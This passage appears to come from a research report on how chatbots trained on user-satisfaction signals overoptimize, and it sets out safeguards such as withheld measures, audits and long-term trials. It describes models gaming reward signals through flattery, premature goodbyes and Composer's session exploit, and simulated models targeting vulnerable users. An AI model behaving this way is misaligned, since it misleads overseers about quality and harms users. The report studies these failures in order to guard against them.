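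Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and similar methods. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods well too, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Response length is one known shortcut, but correcting for it did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

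### A newer test with larger models

Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 era. Aouad and colleagues repeated the basic setup in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the largest possible gain grows roughly like

√(min(log M, K))

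where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. If K is the smaller one, the developer is leaving improvement unused. If log M is smaller, further optimization mostly exploits the reward model's errors.

The logarithm makes data an expensive cure. Increasing M tenfold raises log M by 2.3, and allowing 2.3 more KL divergence in best-of-n sampling means choosing from about ten times as many responses. So if a classifier trained on 100,000 comparisons can safely pick the best of 50, one trained on a million might pick the best of 500. By the formula for the highest of n draws, this would raise the score by only about a third. (Aouad and colleagues' theory leaves some room in these figures.)

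They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and in each case took the largest gain at any n up to 8,192. With noise-free labels, this peak gain closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in M explained only 57 percent of the variation in peak gain. The pattern persisted, somewhat less cleanly, when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

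This supports the idea that newer reward models also have a limit that depends on their data. But the study examined how high quality peaks, not how fast it falls past the peak, and it did not train a policy with reinforcement learning. Its label noise was also random. Unlike random noise, a consistent preference for flattery wouldn't shrink with more data.

### When the model changes its own data

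Real companies don't rely on one frozen classifier forever. They collect new reactions and train again. Gao and colleagues estimate what this might achieve. If the developer divides the distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each, the gold score after reinforcement learning should rise by

β d log k

With β = 0.2 and d = 5, five stages would add about 1.6 points. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay constant. The correction doesn't change the regressional loss in α, and it assumes that the labels keep their meaning.

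Optimizing a model against a satisfaction classifier may change the labels that users provide. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, when a company uses a satisfaction classifier as a reward, the classifier changes the model's answers, which change who uses the product and what those people expect. Their reactions then become the next training data.

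Perdomo and colleagues call a predictor performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped create produces the same predictor. A stable predictor can differ from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest possible error on the data it creates.

In their example, a predictor estimates the chance that a coin lands heads from a feature X, which is either 1 or −1. The true chance also depends on the prediction:

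prediction = 1/2 + θX

true chance = 1/2 + μX + εθX

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the prediction equals the true chance. But the average squared error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.33. That prediction is slightly too extreme, but it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Neither value depends on whether heads is a good outcome.

Retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond only mildly to the predictor. Perdomo and colleagues show that under similar conditions the stable and the optimal predictor are close together. When the data respond strongly, retraining can settle on a poor predictor.

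Suppose 600 of an assistant's 1,000 users want precise answers and 400 want warm ones. Users thank the assistant for 30 percent of answers in the style they want and 10 percent of other answers. Half of the users who don't get the style they want leave.

| | After shipping the precise version | After shipping the warm version |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining users | 800 | 700 |
| Thanks for precise answers | 25% | 18.6% |
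| Thanks for warm answers | 15% | 21.4% |

If an early classifier error leads the company to ship the warm version, new logs will not reveal the mistake, because they contain no reactions from users who have left. Among the 700 who remain, warm answers do get more thanks, so a retrained classifier will correctly score them higher, and the company will keep the warm version. The precise version would have kept more users and earned more thanks per answer.

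Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. He considers an outcome that is partly independent of the model, such as how long people watch a video. It depends on the video's quality, but also on how prominently the platform shows it, which in turn depends on the platform's own prediction. In simplified notation,

average reaction = s + b × prediction

where s is the stable part and b is the strength of the feedback. If the developer retrains repeatedly with a penalty c on large predictions, each new prediction is

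(s + b × old prediction) ÷ (1 + c)

With b = 2 and no penalty, the predictions roughly double each round and grow without bound. With c = 3, they settle at s/2, however wrong the first predictions were. These values are too small, but they still rank the videos by s. Hardt shows that a strong enough penalty can control positive feedback of any strength in this model.

For satisfaction signals, the result is only as good as s, the stable part of users' reactions. It may reflect how useful an answer was, but it may equally reflect a lasting fondness for being agreed with, which retraining would recover just as reliably.

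The ranking can also be wrong if the feedback is stronger for some uses than for others. Suppose s = 0.1 for both coding help and companionship, but b = 0.2 for coding and 0.8 for companionship. Without a penalty, retraining settles at s/(1 − b), which is 0.125 for coding and 0.5 for companionship. The classifier predicts both reactions correctly, but a company that treats its scores as a measure of quality would conclude that its companion is four times as good as its coding assistant.

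### What Meta's correlation supports

The correlation of 0.95 between P[Love] and hearts in live tests comes from ten models that Meta had not directly optimized for hearts, so it is good evidence that P[Love] can compare such models. It can't establish the broader claim by Han and colleagues that they can tell in advance whether "an arbitrary new LLM" will improve or worsen the user experience, as measured by hearts. Training a model on P[Love] favors responses that P[Love] overrates, and the ten models had not been through that selection.

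A correlation also doesn't measure whether predicted gains are the right size. It would be perfect even if the classifier predicted gains twice as large as the real ones for every model. In the best-of-n example, this kind of doubling was the only problem. A company can ignore the error if it only wants to know which of two ordinary versions will get more hearts, but not if it has to decide whether a gain in hearts is worth a loss in helpfulness.

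The two versions that Meta did train on P[Love] provide more relevant evidence. The classifier predicted somewhat larger gains in hearts than either version achieved. This fits the regressional variant, though the difference could be due to chance. Han and colleagues say only that the live gains "directionally track" the scores. The classifier seems to have kept most of its predictive validity, at least under this much optimization.

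Its construct validity looks weaker. Hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, but across the three training runs the helpfulness score fell as hearts increased.

The evidence covers only three models, and the helpfulness score comes from another reward model that makes its own errors. Part of the decline may also have come from devoting a smaller share of training to helpfulness. Even so, hearts are an unreliable measure of help, since a company that saw only the rising rate of hearts would not have known about the decline.

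### When a classifier can still be trusted

A satisfaction classifier is most reliable when the company has optimized only lightly against it. In the example with rare harmful responses, picking the best of four worked nearly as well as it would have if there were no harmful responses, but picking the best of 1,000 was disastrous. Even light optimization leaves the regressional error, and the score overstated the gain by a factor of two for the best of four as well as the best of 100. That error is acceptable if the company uses the score for ranking and not to measure the amount of satisfaction.

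The classifier's scores are also more reliable when the new responses resemble those in its training data. It can probably be used to compare two versions that differ in how they format recipes, but not to compare a version that compliments every user with an older one that rarely did. The company can't detect this problem from the score, because the classifier can output 0.9 whether its training data included thousands of similar responses or none. Even when the training data includes similar responses, accurately predicting a user's reaction doesn't show that the response helped them. That needs separate evidence, which the next section covers.

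Some errors are harmless because the policy can't influence them. Users who tap a heart by accident add noise, but no style of answer gets more of these taps. Companion chats get more hearts than spreadsheet questions, but this raises the scores of all candidate answers to the same prompt about equally, so it hardly affects which one scores highest. A bias toward cheerful answers is harmful because the policy can raise its score by writing more cheerfully.

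An error that cancels out in training on a fixed set of prompts can become exploitable once the model is in use. In that kind of training, the policy can't affect whether the user wants to chat or needs help with a spreadsheet. In a live product, it can end a spreadsheet answer by asking how the user's day is going. If the user answers, the conversation becomes the kind that gets more hearts.

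## Ways to keep a satisfaction measure honest

A developer can protect a satisfaction measure by optimizing for it less, or by collecting evidence that training has had little chance to distort. Most safeguards take the second approach. They vary widely in cost and in how thoroughly they have been tested.

### Limiting the pressure

The simplest safeguard is to give the satisfaction reward a small weight. Han and colleagues tried several weights on heart reactions and found that a small one effectively limited overoptimization. But it only reduces the damage, since most of the increase in goodbyes had already appeared at Meta's lower weight.

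The early chatbots trained without a KL penalty filled their messages with nonsense, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty helps. Meta used one in all three of its runs, so its experiment can't show how much the penalty contributed. Early stopping worked about as well in the simulations by Gao and colleagues, but the developer has to know when to stop and can't tell from the satisfaction score, because it keeps rising.

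Han and colleagues also suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high, but they did not test this. As a made-up example, suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and hearts have a weight of 0.3.

| | Helpfulness | Hearts | Weighted sum | Hearts count only if helpfulness is at least 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature goodbye | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plain answer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
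| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Candid, more useful answer | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The condition stops the goodbye from scoring higher than the plain answer, no matter how much weight hearts are given. It doesn't stop the flattering answer from scoring higher than the more useful one, because both pass the threshold. The condition also depends on the helpfulness score, which comes from another reward model that the policy can learn to exploit.

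Mild optimization can also have strong effects on users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make five versions, from cold and formal (−1) to very warm and eager for a relationship (+1). Users found the moderately warm version (+0.5) most engaging and became most attached to it. Engagement and attachment were both lower at +1. A developer who avoids extremes may therefore end up near the point where attachment is strongest. The median model released in 2025 was already at about 0.28 on this scale.

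### Keeping a second measure out of training

A developer needs a measure outside the reward to tell when the satisfaction score has stopped tracking quality. This could be a sycophancy test, a set of questions with known answers, or ratings from experts. If the satisfaction score rises while results on the outside measure get worse, the developer has optimized for satisfaction too much.

The second measure must make different mistakes from the first. Ratings from a panel are a poor check on flattery if the panel enjoys flattery too. Cheng and colleagues found no clear sign that any trait they tested, such as gender, agreeableness or use of AI, changed people's preference for the supportive replies, so choosing raters more carefully may not help. Asking raters to check specific facts would probably help more than asking them which answer is better.

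A withheld measure becomes a weaker safeguard the more often a company uses it to decide which models to release, even if no model is ever trained on it, because those decisions select for models whose faults it misses. Suppose a company's training process keeps producing models that flatter too much, and its withheld test catches 90 percent of them. Each time a model fails, the company rejects it and trains another. If the test's misses are independent, the chance that at least one flattering model passes is 41 percent after five attempts and 65 percent after ten.

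The problem can be worse in practice because engineers look at why a model failed. If they then add training examples that resemble the failed test questions, the next model may pass the test without flattering people any less in general.

Using new questions for each test helps, and so does telling the engineers only whether the model passed. A company can also keep one extra measure that it never uses to choose between versions, and check it once or twice a year to see whether the other measures have drifted. If the company starts rejecting models because of this extra measure, the measure becomes another release gate and starts to become less reliable too.

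### Re-labeling fresh conversations

A classifier that is accurate on the old model's conversations may not be accurate on the new model's. People can check this directly by labeling a sample of conversations from both models. The labelers shouldn't see the classifier's scores or know which model produced each conversation.

Suppose the classifier marks 80 percent of the old model's conversations as satisfied and 88 percent of the new model's. The labels show that its precision, the share of conversations marked satisfied that really are, has dropped from 0.90 to 0.80. If the classifier misses no satisfied users, then

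true satisfaction = share marked satisfied × precision

which gives 0.80 × 0.90 = 72 percent for the old model and 0.88 × 0.80 = 70.4 percent for the new one. The apparent gain of 8 points is really a loss of 1.6. If the company had assumed that precision was still 0.90, it would have put the new model at 79.2 percent.

The labelers should also check some conversations that the classifier did not mark as satisfied. If 10 percent of those users were satisfied, counting them raises the estimate of true satisfaction by 2 points to 74 percent for the old model, but by only 1.2 points to 71.6 percent for the new one, which has fewer unmarked conversations. The loss therefore grows to 2.4 points.

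An audit of this kind doesn't have to be huge. With 1,000 labels per version, all from conversations marked satisfied, the estimated change in the first calculation is −1.6 points, with a margin of error of about 2.6. This easily rules out a gain of 8 points, but it doesn't establish that satisfaction fell. For that, the company would need at least about 2,700 labels per version, which would bring the margin down to 1.6 points.

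The labels can be wrong too. A labeler who reads a transcript has to guess how the user felt, and the earlier comparisons with users' own ratings show how hard that is. Asking a random sample of users at the end of a conversation avoids the guessing, but many won't answer. Either way, the illustrator who got bad tax advice counts as satisfied. If the company wants to know whether users benefited, the labelers have to check the answers.

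Han and colleagues report that P[Love]'s predicted probabilities matched real reactions reasonably well. They don't say whether they repeated the check on the versions trained for hearts, where it would have been most informative.

### Retraining the classifier

When an audit finds errors, the obvious next step is to retrain the classifier on the new model's conversations. How many of the errors this fixes depends on where the labels come from.

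| Error | After retraining on users' reactions | After retraining on labels from people who check the answers |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier overrates a new style that users find tiresome | Repaired | Repaired |
| Users thank the model for wrong answers | Remains | Repaired if the labelers spot the mistakes |
| Users like advice that harms them months later | Remains | Mostly remains |
| Displeased users leave the product | Remains | Remains |

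Retraining can also bring back an old problem. Suppose the first classifier penalized rude answers, and the policy stopped writing them. The new logs then contain no rude answers, so a classifier trained only on them has no examples of how users react to rudeness. The next policy could become rude again without losing any reward. Keeping some old conversations in the training data prevents this.

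A retrained classifier also uses a different scale, so its scores for the new model can't be compared with the old classifier's scores for the old model. To compare the models, the company has to run both models' conversations through the same classifier. Frequent retraining doesn't fix a gap in the data. Cursor collected new data every few hours, but still had to repair its reward when Composer learned to exploit the fact that some sessions were discarded.

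### What recommender systems learned by asking

Social media companies faced the gap between behavior and satisfaction years before chatbot companies did. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied it on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, and Twitter's own experiments had found that it increased the time people spent on the site. The researchers asked the users whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones collected.

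Overall, users preferred the algorithm's choices only slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations. They valued the political tweets it chose less than the recent political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets it chose also expressed much more anger. Judged by time spent on the site, the algorithm would have looked like a clear success.

But users' stated preferences were also biased, toward views they agreed with. Milli and colleagues simulated a timeline from the ten tweets each user said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward that side stayed about the same. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a larger selection might have produced a better timeline. Still, asking people what they want to see does not remove their preference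 for agreement, and a chatbot company should expect the same.

These users gave their answers right after reading each tweet. A company needs a different kind of experiment to find out how a product affects people over months.

### Measuring slow changes in users

Google faced this problem with search ads. Showing more ads brings in money at once, but people who see many bad ads may learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why running an A/B test for longer doesn't work well. The immediate effect of the extra ads changes with the season and with other updates, which can hide the slow change in how users respond to ads.

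Their solution was to add a final phase. For about three months, one group gets the old version and the other gets the new one. Then both get the same version. If the groups were alike at the start, any remaining difference in behavior must come from their different experiences during those three months.

The results arrive only at the end of the experiment, so Google also drew a fresh random group every day from users who normally saw the old version, and showed them the new version for that day only. Comparing this group with people who had used the new version for weeks shows how users are changing during the experiment, because both groups see the same thing that day.

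These studies led Google to cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that people changed their behavior because of the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked. The team used this finding to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements. But each three-month study gave them only one data point for the model, and the account comes from Google employees.

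A company could copy the design by giving one group of users a flattering assistant for three months and another group a plainer one. It could then switch both groups to the plainer assistant and compare how often they check its claims or how they react when it disagrees with them.

Another option is a long-running control group. Collis reports in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* that Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day and keeps some users out of all of them to measure the combined effect over time. Such a group could help a company that makes an AI assistant notice gradual changes that it might miss if it compared each version only with the previous one. The results would be harder to interpret for an assistant, though, because a control group kept on a year-old version would also go without that year's improvements in coding and math. If those users were less satisfied,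 that wouldn't prove that changes to the assistant's personality were good.

### Reflective ratings and simulated hindsight

Waiting months for each rating is impractical when training needs thousands of them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead simulated what happens after the user acts on the advice. A language model played a customer shopping with a chatbot's help, for example for a TV with 8K resolution. It chose a product, found out whether the product met the requirement, and only then rated the chatbot.

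The method works because the outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. A false claim of 8K resolution may persuade the customer to buy the TV, but it doesn't change the TV's actual resolution. If the simulator instead based the outcome on the chatbot's claim, lying would be rewarded again.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use either a chatbot trained on immediate ratings or one trained on ratings after the outcome.

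| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely differ, so an A/B test based on them would have found nothing wrong with the first chatbot. This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating matters, but the task was easy for the method because the requirement was clear and participants learned the outcome within the same session. Nobody can simulate the outcome of a personal decision, such as whether to leave a husband, as neatly.

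### Trials that followed people for weeks

Delayed measures can show that an assistant helped. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to change how people thought about their breakup. A month later, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the treatment group and 7.3 in the control group. The advantage was smaller than after a week, and only 173 people answered the one-month survey.

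The control group matters here because people tend to get over a breakup anyway. Repeated use can also change people's opinions of a chatbot, whichever version they use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalized answers did. A company that compared surveys from before and after launching personalization might have credited the new feature with the effects of repeated use.

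Missing answers can also distort a survey. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, but reached only 439 of them again about a year later, so the researchers applied a statistical correction. Without one, the result can be far off. Suppose 60 percent of users still think well of an assistant's advice, and half of them answer the survey, but only a quarter of the other users do. Then 75 percent of the answers will be favorable.

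Two randomized trials had different results on whether asking users later corrects for an assistant's superficial appeal. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Users never found them more helpful. A company that waited a month to ask would have judged warmth much less favorably.

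*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 participants. Some discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and others used no chatbot. People consistently rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than the neutral one and felt increasingly understood by it. But the sycophantic group was less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

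A possible explanation is that people get used to charm but not to being agreed with. The two studies used different chatbots and questions, so this is a guess. Ibrahim and colleagues found the problem by asking about the rest of people's lives. Asking users about the chatbot again after three weeks would not have revealed it. The difference was small, and they had planned the question as exploratory, so the result needs replication.

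### Does long-term satisfaction measure dependence?

OpenAI promised in April 2025 to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Critics can object that people may stay satisfied with a product, and keep using it, because they depend on it. If so, a company that switches from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to long-term satisfaction could end up with a model that is harder to give up rather than more useful.

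Kirk and colleagues' results give this objection some support. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. Over the month, the warmer versions lost much of their appeal, yet users became sadder about conversations ending. After the study, people who had used a warmer version also intended more strongly to seek AI companionship. About 23 percent of participants across all versions came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person will show this pattern.

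One reply is that attachment isn't harmful in itself. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement also fades in a good marriage while attachment deepens. But in their study the feeling of being understood declined too, and the warmer versions of the chatbot had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health. These findings weaken the comparison with marriage, though they don't show that the chatbot did harm. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and saying that one will miss something is very different from being addicted to it.

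A second way is to measure return visits and satisfaction separately. If people return more often but like the product less, the company should not count the extra visits as satisfaction. It has to ask people how much they like the product, because a log of visits looks the same whether they like it more or less.

The best safeguard is to measure something outside the product, such as loneliness, distress, or whether a decision worked out. Dependence can't improve these outcomes as directly as it raises return visits. The breakup study shows that a chatbot can do well on such a measure, so the test isn't biased against AI. *Living with AI Companions* found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, but the study did not randomly assign anyone to use a companion.

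So the objection holds for retention and largely holds for repeated satisfaction surveys, but it is much weaker for outcomes in people's lives. Many other things also affect those outcomes, which makes effects on them harder to detect. A trial needs about 400 people per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on social satisfaction, and about 40,000 per group for an effect a tenth as large. Large companies have enough users for this, but most outside researchers don't.

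### Vulnerable users and qualitative review

Averages can hide serious harm to a few people, as they did with the simulated users who rewarded bad advice. A company should report results separately for people at higher risk, such as those who use the assistant for hours a day or mention a mental health crisis. It should compare rates of harmful answers between groups, because exploited users may give the highest ratings.

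Harm to a small group of users is hard to detect. Suppose 2 percent of users are vulnerable, and an A/B test gives each of two versions to 5,000 people. Each version then has about 100 vulnerable users. If harmful answers affect 5 of them under the old version and 10 under the new one, the difference could easily be due to chance, even though the number has doubled. The company would have to collect extra conversations from this group to find out. Checking many groups, on the other hand, makes false alarms likely. With 20 groups and the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent if the tests are independent.

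Identifying vulnerable users carries a risk too. In the simulations, the model could tell from notes about each user whom it could exploit. A company that labels users as vulnerable for its reports should keep those labels away from the model during training, because they may allow it to target those users.

Qualitative review can catch problems that nobody has thought to count. Before their main study, Akbulut and colleagues read conversations from a two-day pilot with 119 people. They noticed the model sometimes escalated the emotional content, so they changed its instructions. OpenAI's testers also felt something was wrong with GPT-4o, but the company went with the A/B results instead.

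Review works as a safeguard only if reviewers can stop a release that has good metrics, as OpenAI has since promised they can. But reviewers read few conversations and may object to a style just because it is new. To reduce both risks, a company can have reviewers write down their objections before they see the A/B results, and then check a larger sample of conversations for the behavior they described.

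### Which safeguards have the best evidence

The table ranks the safeguards by how well researchers have tested them with real users or models.

| Safeguard | Main evidence | Can outsiders use it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asking later, especially about outcomes | Several randomized trials and Google's long-term experiments | Yes, with recruited users, but not for control groups inside a product |
| 2. Limiting the pressure | Meta's three training runs and simulations; none for the helpfulness condition | No |
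| 3. Separate results for vulnerable users | Simulated users and one four-week trial | Partly |
| 4. Qualitative review with a veto | The GPT-4o update and a small pilot | They can review released models but can't block a release |
| 5. Retraining the classifier | Mostly theory | No |
| 6. Re-labeling conversations | Arithmetic | Only with access to logs |
| 7. Withholding a measure | Statistical reasoning | They can build one, but can't tell whether the developer has trained on something similar |

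Re-labeling would rank higher for a company deciding what to do first. It ranks low here only because no experiment has tested whether it leads to better releases. It measures the classifier's errors directly, and a few thousand labels cost little compared with training a model.

The evidence for the first safeguard is also incomplete. The trials show that questions asked later reveal things that immediate ratings miss, but only the shopping experiment trained a model on the later answers and checked the result with people.

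To check a company's satisfaction figures, outsiders would need random samples of conversations from the old and new versions, with the classifier's score for each conversation. They would also need a list of every measure the company used in training or in choosing a release. The list would have to cover rejected versions, because otherwise outsiders couldn't tell how many versions the company tried before one passed.
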